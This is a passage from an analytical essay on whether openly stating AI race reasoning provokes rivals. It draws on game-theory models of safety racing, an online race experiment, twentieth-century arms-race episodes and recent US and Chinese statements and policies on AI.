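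Secrecy also affects the rival's pace. A firm that hears nothing becomes increasingly convinced, up to a limit, that its rival has made the first breakthrough. This makes it slow down if it has no breakthrough of its own and work harder if it has one. A leader that says nothing about its progress should therefore expect a rival that is keeping up to accelerate anyway, though perhaps more gradually.

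Some evidence for the split between encouragement and discouragement comes from the drug industry, where companies publicly register their clinical trials. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) found that drug companies cut back on research when a strong rival registered a new trial and invested more when a weak rival did. The discouraging effect was stronger in areas of medicine where trials usually succeed, which makes sense if a strong company's trial there looks close to a finished drug.

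AI developers probably behave more like Ding's laboratories than like discouraged drug companies, at least near the front. DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's o1 shows that at least one lead could be challenged. Race reasoning also implies that nobody has won yet but that a lead could become permanent. A rival that accepts both claims has a strong reason to speed up when it hears of another's progress. But a rival with far fewer chips might conclude that it can't win and put its money into applications instead.

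A speaker who justifies racing by saying "They are right behind us" also tells the rival that the two sides are level, which is when Kocourek's firms work hardest. Claiming an enormous lead would discourage the rival more, if the rival believed it, but it would also undermine the speaker's case for racing. Candid race reasoning is therefore likely to provoke the rival more than a boast would, though only if the rival did not already know how close the contest was.

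Competitors may hide their progress even if no one advises them to. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that excessively large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing intermediate breakthroughs. The more firmly AI developers believe that the winner will take everything, the less they will want to reveal about their progress.

### Information and the risk of disaster

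A race can intensify without anyone speeding up, if competitors take less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this possibility in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends their model. Each firm has a capability, which measures how fast it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows the firm down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the firm with the highest score wins. Enmity, e, measures how much firms mind losing, from 0, where a firm is as happy for its rival to win safely as to win itself, to 1, where it regards losing as no better than a disaster.

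Suppose everyone knows that the leading firm is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, is s, the runner-up could still win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the firms. The runner-up is therefore content to lose as long as s ≤ Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so there is a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

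Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that giving firms more knowledge of their positions can raise the risk of disaster. Take two firms with e = 1, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 0.5. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is one-sixth and the average risk is about 83 per cent. If neither firm knows any capability, even its own, safety is 0.25 and the risk is 75 per cent. The risk is higher with public capabilities because firms that know they are nearly level abandon almost all precautions, and the extra care firms take when they know they are far apart is not enough to make up for it.

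This is an argument for keeping quiet about the rival's position and one's own, and it doesn't directly concern motives. But talking about motives could matter if it raised enmity. Suppose hostile talk by the leader raised the runner-up's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The runner-up would become more willing to cut corners to win, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 would have to halve its safety from 0.5 to 0.25 to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman treat enmity as fixed, so this goes beyond their result. It is still one of the more plausible ways for a speech to make a race more dangerous, because a speech could raise enmity without containing any news about progress.

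Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how safety investment changes when competitors in an international race have unequal capabilities and are uncertain about those capabilities. Here too, the technology can harm everyone, so what each side knows about the other affects how much risk it takes.

In the 2016 model, each firm chooses once and can't respond to what its rival does. More information looks better when firms can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

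In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from developing more powerful technology, so it ends once both have stopped. The firms then keep earning money from what they have already built. Early on, each firm wants to keep going regardless of what its rival does. Later, when the risk is higher, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

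If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends no later than the point at which a firm would no longer gain from continuing after a rival level with it had stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

Delays in the news make matters worse, because a firm that has stopped falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger continues too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. There are also equilibria in which both stop, so slow news makes disaster possible but not inevitable. If news travels fast enough, and certain conditions on profits and risk hold, the race ends in every equilibrium, though the technology goes past the stopping point by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the average delay.

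In one numerical example, a continuing race brings disaster after one unit of time on average, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units to arrive on average. Firms that trust each other to behave sensibly can apparently tolerate long delays in such news.

Distrust does more damage. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, whatever happens, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a little more trust, faster news can make things worse before it makes them better. In the same numerical example, if each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is capable of stopping, slow news still allows them to stop together at a moment they both expect. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again when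 the delay falls below about 0.6 units, because a firm can then risk stopping first and waiting for its rival to notice.

Stated motives can affect this kind of trust. A developer that says it must race no matter what, because a rival would otherwise get there first, is telling its rivals that it would not stop even if they did. A developer that would stop if others did has a reason to say so, as Hassabis and Amodei both did. Such statements are not binding and are hard to verify, but a developer that stays silent gives its rival even less reason for trust.

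In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can secretly build a larger lead before its rival can respond and so gains more from cheating. This is nearly the opposite of the 2016 result, because a firm that can see its rival's capabilities can also hold back when its rival does. AI laboratories watch each other's releases and change their plans accordingly, so the newer models seem closer to the present situation. The 2016 model would fit better if the race depended on one final decision about how much testing to skip.

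### An experiment with a small race

All of these results depend on competitors who calculate carefully. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a race online. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

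Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

A nine-round game with the 90 per cent maximum shows how tempting this was. Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe once, against a rival who always chose Safe, could expect about 99, because a lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize.

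The main predictions the researchers registered before collecting data failed. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but from the second round onwards, players in both groups chose it 56 per cent of the time. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict how they played, but it didn't. After seeing the first results, the researchers added the 10 per cent group, whose members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

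Fernández Domingos and Han also ran analyses that they had not registered in advance. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when a rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as when the rival had chosen Safe, controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race.

Part of this may not be copying, because some pairs probably settled into risky play together, which would make each player's moves seem to follow the other's. The preregistered statistical model accounts for such differences between pairs, and its comparable estimate is less than half as large and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

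The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, and the paper's title gives it more weight than the results justify. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely than those ahead to switch to Unsafe. This difference was barely significant in a model that accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant in one that didn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimates point, if anything, the other way.

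Participants could see the rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position, and they had no way to send a message. The experiment therefore offers some support for the idea that people cut corners when they see a rival doing so, but it didn't test whether they would do the same after hearing a rival explain why it wanted to win. They could easily behave differently in that case, because a player who chose Safe while the rival chose Unsafe has already lost half a step, whereas one who only reads "I have to win this" has lost nothing yet and can wait a round to see what the rival does.

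## Earlier arms races in which leaders explained themselves or kept silent

The players in that experiment saw what a rival did but never heard why. Governments in real arms races have usually had more information. In the twentieth century one government published the theory behind its fleet, scientists working for another stopped publishing, an official announced that his side was ahead, and a president described the arms race as a trap. None of them explained their reasoning about the race in quite the way AI leaders do, but each time a rival had to interpret a statement or a silence.

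### The German Navy Law of 1900

In 1900 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office, asked parliament to double the battle fleet. He had to give parliament his reasons, which Britain could then read too. A memorandum attached to the bill set out what became known as the risk theory. Germany needed only enough ships that, even for the country with the largest navy, fighting it would involve "such risks as to make that Power's own supremacy doubtful", in the translation in the Government of Canada's *Naval Service of Canada*. Germany's fleet could be smaller because the country with the largest navy could rarely bring all its ships together. Under this theory, Britain might win a war with Germany but would lose too many ships to hold off its other rivals, so it would prefer not to fight.

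That passage doesn't name Britain, though no other country fitted the description. German officials were blunter in private. In an internal draft from that February, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900), they calculated that the new law would raise the German battle fleet from a third of England's strength to two-thirds. They predicted that England couldn't keep pace because it had so many ageing ships to replace and such trouble finding sailors. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, describes a further aim of using the fleet to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. So the published reason was genuine but incomplete, because Tirpitz withheld the aim of coercing Britain and the expectation that it could not respond.

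According to Bönker, British naval officials soon noticed the programme and its anti-British purpose, but they planned mainly around France and Russia until well after 1906. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, later listed how many capital ships (the largest warships) each country started building.

| Year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 2 |
| 1906 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 |
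| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 8, plus 2 from Australia and New Zealand | 4 |

From 1905 to 1908, Britain and Germany each started twelve large ships. If the memorandum provoked Britain into building faster, the effect took nine years to appear. By then Japan had destroyed Russia's fleet, Britain had settled its quarrels with France and Russia, and Germany had passed two more navy laws, the second of which raised its building rate to four large ships a year. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, adds that Britain's *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made every older battleship obsolete, ending Britain's lead in them.

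The 1909 jump, Britain's largest single response, also came partly from fear of what Germany might be hiding. Bönker reports that the British suspected Germany of secretly speeding up construction. This makes it harder to argue that silence would have kept the peace.

British officials put little weight on what Germany said about its motives. Crowe (1907), a Foreign Office official, told the foreign secretary in *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* that Germany was either deliberately seeking dominance or expanding without any clear plan. He argued that Britain did not have to decide which theory was right, because a Germany that drifted into dominance would be just as dangerous. He thought Britain should discourage Germany by "ocular demonstration", laying down two ships for every German one. But he also wanted Britain to state as publicly as possible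 that it would not obstruct peaceful German expansion, and that it would resist as soon as Germany harmed British or allied interests.

In a secret memorandum of August 1912, the Admiralty rejected each explanation that Germans had given for their fleet, citing the ships themselves. A navy for protecting colonies would have had cruisers all over the world, but Germany kept its battleships in home waters. The Admiralty also suspected that Germany had planned the whole fleet in 1900 and announced it in stages because its neighbours "might well have been shocked" to hear everything at once. If Germany did keep quiet to avoid alarming its rivals, its silence only made the Admiralty expect more to come. The Admiralty had its own motive, however, because it was writing to persuade Canada to help pay for the navy.

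Historians disagree about how much Germany drove British policy. Some "revisionists" argue that the Admiralty was mostly worried about France and Russia and used the German fleet as an excuse for bigger budgets. Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, replies that Britain had ordered 32 modern battleships by August 1914 and stationed all of them facing Germany. This evidence seems stronger for the last years of the race than for the first. Longson (2014) traces British fear of Germany to anxieties about the empire that were already strong by 1902. In *Sea Power and Naval Strength*, a German appraisal from the time, Maltzahn (1914) blames British overreaction and miscalculation. None of these accounts relies much on the wording of the 1900 memorandum in its explanation.

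Germany's stated motive did help people in Britain who already wanted more ships. In December 1912 The Spectator (1912) welcomed the Admiralty's decision to quote it to the Canadians, calling it a "complete answer" to people who doubted that German battleships were meant for fighting British ones. A stated motive can still help one side of a rival's domestic debate twelve years later.

Tirpitz's candour may also have carried a different risk, because it revealed the weak point in his plan: the theory depended on Britain having other naval enemies. Britain's agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 removed that condition. But there is little reason to think Britain made them because it had read the memorandum, and Crowe says the agreement with France came from a wish to settle old disputes.

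### The missing papers on fission

Physicists discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and people quickly saw that this might make a bomb possible. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery during 1939, calls this "common knowledge". Soviet scientists read the same journals as everyone else. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), a Soviet scientist urged the military use of atomic energy and based the case on recent research papers, most of them from abroad.

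By then American physicists had begun to keep their results out of the journals so as not to help Germany, but their silence alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself. According to Scientific Russia's short biographical note *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Flyorov was serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army in 1942 when he came across some recent foreign journals and noticed that the articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union start work on one too.

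This is evidence against the fourth premise of the case for silence, that silence would avoid the harm. Flyorov could draw his conclusion because physicists who had been publishing eagerly all stopped at about the same time. If nuclear physics had always been secret, he could have inferred nothing from the lack of papers. By the same reasoning, a government that has explained itself for years reveals more by falling silent than one that never explained anything.

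Flyorov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests, because Soviet spies had already reported on British and American work. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that intelligence reports of large efforts in both countries began to reach Moscow shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. One of the spies, John Cairncross, worked for a British minister. According to Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, he began copying secret documents after Moscow sent out a questionnaire on the subject that summer. The army recalled Flyorov from the front only in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed what he suspected.

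The discovery did not produce an immediate race either. Stalin started only a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and the Wilson Center describes the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, pleading with the head of the secret police for more support. The Soviet Union was fighting for its survival and had little to spare. Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Of the missing papers, the stolen documents and the weapon itself, the weapon seems to have had by far the largest effect.

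Silence is also easy to misread. American physicists had not replied to Flyorov's own discovery either, and some Soviets apparently took this as another sign of a bomb project. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, suggests instead that Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler had put the Americans off corresponding with Soviet scientists. The blog is a weak source for what anyone was thinking, but the silence was ambiguous, and anyone who noticed it had to guess the reason.

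The physicists hid measurements that a rival could have used directly. Their secrecy could easily have been worthwhile even if it revealed that a project existed. A leader who hides a motive protects no such information.

Britain and the United States began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. They never explained this to Stalin, even after he became their ally. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race after the war, but they refused. Nobody knows whether telling him would have helped. Keeping quiet did not prevent the race, and it meant that Stalin learned of the project from spies, who had no reason to present his allies' motives favorably.

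### Gilpatric's announcement of American superiority

Kennedy became president in January 1961 after warning during his campaign of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Within weeks his defence officials found that the United States was ahead. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, later told WGBH that the secretary, Robert McNamara, said so to reporters at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House. After that, officials began to publicize the finding deliberately.

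The best-known attempt was Gilpatric's speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961. He said the United States had so powerful a nuclear force that an enemy who provoked its use would be committing "an act of self-destruction". He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take "the Kremlin boasts" at face value, according to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*. Time's *Our Real Strength* called the speech the administration's "sternest warning yet" to Russia and noted that Kennedy and the State Department had approved it.

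In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that the administration wanted the disclosure to convince the Soviet Union that the United States would meet any threat to Berlin, and to persuade its European allies to build up their conventional forces. He went to Europe right after the disclosure and found that having the figures in public made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier, so disclosure had at least one benefit unrelated to the Soviet Union.

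He was less confident in private. Twelve days before the speech, in Gilpatric (1961), *Letter from Gilpatric to President Kennedy, October 9*, he asked for approval to prepare a large programme of nuclear tests. He wrote that the most serious gaps in data concerned how vulnerable America's long-range missiles were and how to design defences against Soviet ones. These gaps would not have fitted well in a speech about overwhelming strength, and neither would the administration's argument with the Air Force, which at first wanted several thousand of the new Minuteman missiles and was furious to get a thousand.

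The Soviet leaders learned that the Americans also knew how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, and were prepared to say so publicly. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had gained a good deal from other countries' uncertainty about his forces, and he could not go on bluffing once the bluff had become common knowledge. Smith (1961), in *Memorandum from Smith to National Security Council, November 1*, circulated a draft statement for Kennedy that repeated the claim: "We have not lost our lead".

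In May 1962, seven months after the Hot Springs speech, the Soviet leadership decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who had worked on the speech, came to think that it had contributed. In the book extract posted as Ellsberg (2022), *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961*, he accepts some of the blame for "greasing the skids" toward the crisis. Ellsberg had inside knowledge of the American side but did not witness the Soviet decision, and people who confess may overrate their own importance.

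The obvious case for his view is that medium-range missiles in Cuba were a quick and inexpensive way to threaten American cities, which a government would want if everyone had just learned how small its long-range force was. But there are other explanations. Khrushchev said he wanted to protect Cuba, which the United States had already tried to invade using Cuban exiles in April 1961. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey, across the Soviet border. And the American build-up would have left him far behind even if no one had given a speech about it.

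The speech could still have mattered if it turned a weakness that Khrushchev could tolerate in private into a public humiliation. To separate that effect from the effect of the missiles themselves, a historian would need evidence that Soviet leaders discussed the speech when they discussed Cuba. Without that evidence, we can reasonably guess that the speech contributed to the crisis, but we can't claim that it caused it.

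### Kennedy at American University

Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy (1963) described the arms race to a graduating class in Washington as a "vicious and dangerous cycle", driven by mutual distrust and by the weapons each side built in response to the other's. He was publicly explaining a security dilemma that he was caught in himself. He said the two strongest countries were also the two in most danger of devastation. In passages quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, he also complained that both were spending enormous sums on weapons instead of on fighting ignorance, poverty and disease, where the money would have been better spent.

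Moscow learned nothing new about the arms race from this alone. But Kennedy paired it with a promise that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained, as American University's *60th Anniversary of Kennedy Commencement Speech* (2023) recounts. Wilson Center's *President Kennedy’s Momentous Two Days of Peace and Freedom in June, 1963* overstates the offer by describing it as a promise to halt all testing. The United States could still test underground, and did.

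Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech, and Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best by any president since Roosevelt. Eight weeks after the speech, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Kennedy's speech was not the only cause of the treaty. The three governments had agreed to hold talks in Moscow before he gave it, and he used it to announce them. The Cuban crisis had also recently frightened both sides. Unlike the American public, Soviet leaders knew that Kennedy had secretly promised to remove the American missiles from Turkey to end that crisis, and the missiles were gone by the time he spoke. Khrushchev could therefore take into account that Kennedy had kept this promise when judging his friendly words.

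It also helped that the ban was easy to check. Other countries can detect an atmospheric explosion from far away. A ban on underground tests would have needed inspections, and the two sides could not agree on them, so they left those tests out.

The race continued in other ways, with both countries testing underground and the Soviet Union building many missiles later in the decade. Historians usually attribute that build-up to the American lead and the Soviet humiliation over Cuba. Kennedy's speech is an unlikely cause, since it asked for restraint.

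### Threats, offers and the actions behind them

The cases differ in several ways that might explain what the rival did next.

| | Threat or offer | New to the rival? | What went with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy Law memorandum, 1900 | Threat, presented as defence | The theory was, but the law itself revealed the fleet | Battleships |
| Withheld fission papers | Neither | Yes for Flyorov, but spies soon told Moscow more | A secret bomb project |
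| Gilpatric speech, 1961 | Threat | Only that the Americans knew and would say so | More missiles |
| American University speech, 1963 | Offer | The promise on testing was new, the description of the race was not | A halt to atmospheric tests, and talks |

The clearest contrast is between Gilpatric and Kennedy, who belonged to the same administration and addressed the same rival less than two years apart. Gilpatric told the Soviet Union that it was losing and had better behave, while Kennedy told it that both countries were in danger and proposed a step they could take together. Both men meant what they said, so candour can't explain why Gilpatric's speech may have helped to cause a crisis while Kennedy's helped to produce a treaty. The content had changed, but so had the situation. By 1963 Khrushchev had just seen how dangerous confrontation could be, which makes it harder to attribute the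 different outcomes to the content of the speeches alone.

Whether a statement revealed anything new seems to have mattered less. The Gilpatric speech contained almost nothing that Khrushchev didn't already know, yet it is the most likely of the four to have provoked a rival. Britain kept worrying about France even though the 1900 memorandum contained an entire strategic theory. This fits the argument that a public statement can do harm by making a known fact impossible to ignore.

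In every case the rival closely watched what the other side was building. Crowe and the Admiralty looked at Germany's ships, and when these contradicted German assurances that the fleet was defensive, the British based their judgment on the ships. Stalin committed himself fully to building a bomb once the American one had exploded.

### What four cases cannot settle

These cases are famous because something dramatic followed them. For every speech that people connect with a crisis, there must be dozens that the rival soon forgot and few people have written about, so a sample of famous speeches will make speeches look more powerful than they are.

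Successful secrecy leaves little evidence, so the historical record probably makes it look less effective than it was. Flyorov's story is well known because he noticed the missing papers. If a scientist in another country failed to notice a similar gap, and his government never started a weapons programme, there would be no such story about him.

There are also too few cases to separate the causes. A statement can be a threat or an offer, can tell a rival something new or confirm what it already knew, and can come with or without actions. That makes eight combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The most important gap is that nobody in these examples relied on words alone. Tirpitz was building ships, Gilpatric's government was buying missiles, and Kennedy stopped atmospheric tests. The cases therefore give neither advocates of silence nor their critics a clean test of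 whether explaining a build-up alarms a rival more than the build-up alone would.

### Where AI differs

British officials could give little weight to German explanations because they could see the ships themselves. A battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide. AI capabilities are much harder to count, so what leaders say may matter more in an AI race than it did in the naval one.

The response can also come much faster in AI. Britain had nine years between Tirpitz's memorandum and its largest building programme, which gave its leaders time to cut construction and try to negotiate. DeepSeek needed four months to respond to OpenAI's first reasoning model. A government that overreacts to a speech about AI could do a lot before anyone can correct the misunderstanding.

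In the earlier races, a country could come second and survive. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and then caught up. People who use race reasoning about AI often believe that whoever falls behind will be unable to catch up. If a rival believes this too, hearing that it is behind could frighten it much more than Gilpatric's speech frightened Khrushchev.

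In the earlier races, governments controlled the fleets and the bombs. Tirpitz did not have to find customers for his battleships or stop his engineers from joining the Royal Navy. AI companies have to attract investors and staff, and their product releases reveal much about their progress. They could hardly keep as quiet as the wartime physicists, whose silence itself revealed that they had something to hide.

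## American race talk and what China and rival laboratories did

Since 2024 a congressional commission, the White House and the heads of several large AI companies have said openly that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. If stating race reasoning makes a rival speed up, two years of such statements should have visibly affected what China did.

### What Americans said

The argument was public before any official adopted it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would let it slow down later to make AI safe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his proposal to offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. Officials and companies later made the argument too. Most of their statements below are quoted by Arbel and Tokson and by Rendall and colleagues.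 Anthropic's statement comes from its essay on where the two countries might stand in 2028.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| July 2025 | The White House, in its action plan *Winning the Race* | The country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" |
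| By May 2026 | Pete Hegseth, secretary of defense | "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" |
| 10 August 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | Stresses actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" |
| 13 September 2026 | President Trump | "whoever wins AI, wins" |

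Hegseth came closest to candid disclosure, because he explained why he accepted a danger while ordering the armed forces to build AI into their systems. The commission's proposal was more alarming but carried less weight, because the commission only advises Congress and no such programme followed in the next few months. Zuckerberg and Anthropic both wanted to hold China back as well as stay ahead of it, and a Chinese official could reasonably find that more hostile than a wish to win.

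China learned little about American motives from most of this that it had not already learned from the chip controls of October 2022. Chinese officials may have learned from the commission, though, that people close to Congress were thinking about AGI in particular. By the time Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", the first premise of the argument for silence was hard to defend.

Chinese analysts had reasons both to believe American race talk and to doubt it. Leaders of both parties warn about falling behind China, so a rival can't expect the next election to change that view. Vice President Vance has said that pausing could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said that a country behind China on AI would "fall behind everywhere". But the Trump administration has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by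 letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A government that really believed the winner would take everything would have little reason to sell advanced chips to its rival.

Chinese releases can also prompt American race talk. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, Amodei wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line he discussed in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He said that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. Anyone who notices only that Chinese releases and American race talk increase together could easily get the cause backwards.

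### China before the commission's report

China wanted to lead in AI long before any of these statements. In July 2017 its State Council published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's Chinese business, later called the victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the best human Go players China's "Sputnik moment". If he is right, a demonstration of what AI could do motivated China more than any foreign leader's speech.

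In July 2024, four months before the commission reported, the Communist Party's Central Committee named AI among eight technologies it considered critical to "Chinese-style modernization" and called for a system to oversee AI safety. China Brief's *Survey* (2024), which describes that decision, adds that Beijing had already given firms such as Baidu and Tencent resources to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. The state had set up its third chip investment fund that May, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

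Companies had their own ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

The survey, carried out in April 2024, covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train many of China's future officials and engineers. Eighty per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 43 per cent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, while 35 per cent supported one. Yet 61 per cent doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. That last figure should be treated with some caution because the view matches the government's position and the students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Still, the answers seem to reflect enthusiasm for a useful technology more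 than fear of an American superweapon.

### China after the report

In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was now the company's primary objective. Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing over three years. In September 2025 Wu described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from the following month, headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence", as evidence against their own view. Wu's statements are the best evidence in the Chinese record that American talk had an effect, since a leading company took up the goal within a year of the commission's report. But Alibaba was not spending as if it expected the winner to take everything, given that Amazon alone planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025.

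The Chinese government's own statements had a different emphasis. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should concentrate its strength on mastering advanced chips and basic software, but also that AI could be an international public good. In July, three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. He was speaking at an annual conference in Shanghai whose date had been set long before, so the timing doesn't show that he was responding to the White House. In August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, whose main targets are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

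A government racing to superintelligence would be unlikely to write that policy. It would presumably give its scarce chips to one or two laboratories and put off getting AI assistants into factories. However, it might do this secretly while publishing a reassuring policy, and nobody can rule that out from public documents.

### The case that the talk creates the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of race rhetoric, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The story assumes that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can then keep its advantage indefinitely. He finds it plausible that AI will reach such a point, but he objects to treating China as though it had already accepted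 those assumptions and acted on them.

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay lends this some support. While urging America to race, he wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI", so even a leading advocate of racing did not think the Chinese Communist Party had started racing by then.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reached a similar judgement in October 2026. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say that China isn't obviously talking or behaving "at any rate in public" as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They fear that American talk will persuade it to start. They also expect officials everywhere to be tempted to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because nobody has experienced it. If Chinese leaders dismiss it now, American leaders who keep calling it the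 key to world power are giving them reasons to take it seriously.

If China was still not racing to superintelligence in October 2026, then two years of loud American race talk had not made it race. That weakens the evidence that such talk makes rivals race. Rendall and colleagues could reasonably reply that the effect takes time, since Britain's largest response to Tirpitz took nine years. They could also reasonably reply that the effect will come suddenly once Washington turns the talk into a government programme, but then the programme would be the main cause.

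### The case that China has its own reasons

China could want powerful AI even if no American had ever mentioned a race. Its leaders hope AI will bring growth, military strength and control at home, and its companies want customers. The analyst Dan Wang, author of a book comparing China and the United States, wrote in late 2025 that China was behind "but not by years" and that its laboratories were "doggedly in pursuit". He doubts that either country will gain a decisive advantage by building superintelligence first, because the Chinese laboratories would probably follow soon after. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes him at length.

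Ó hÉigeartaigh and Wang can both be right. A company can pursue American laboratories by copying each advance as quickly as it can, whether or not it believes that the first to build superintelligence will rule the world. The difference matters for the case for silence because a company that is only pursuing keeps roughly to the leader's pace, so the speed of American progress affects it more than what Americans say. A company that also believed the winner would take all would take greater risks, such as abandoning safety tests to save a month.

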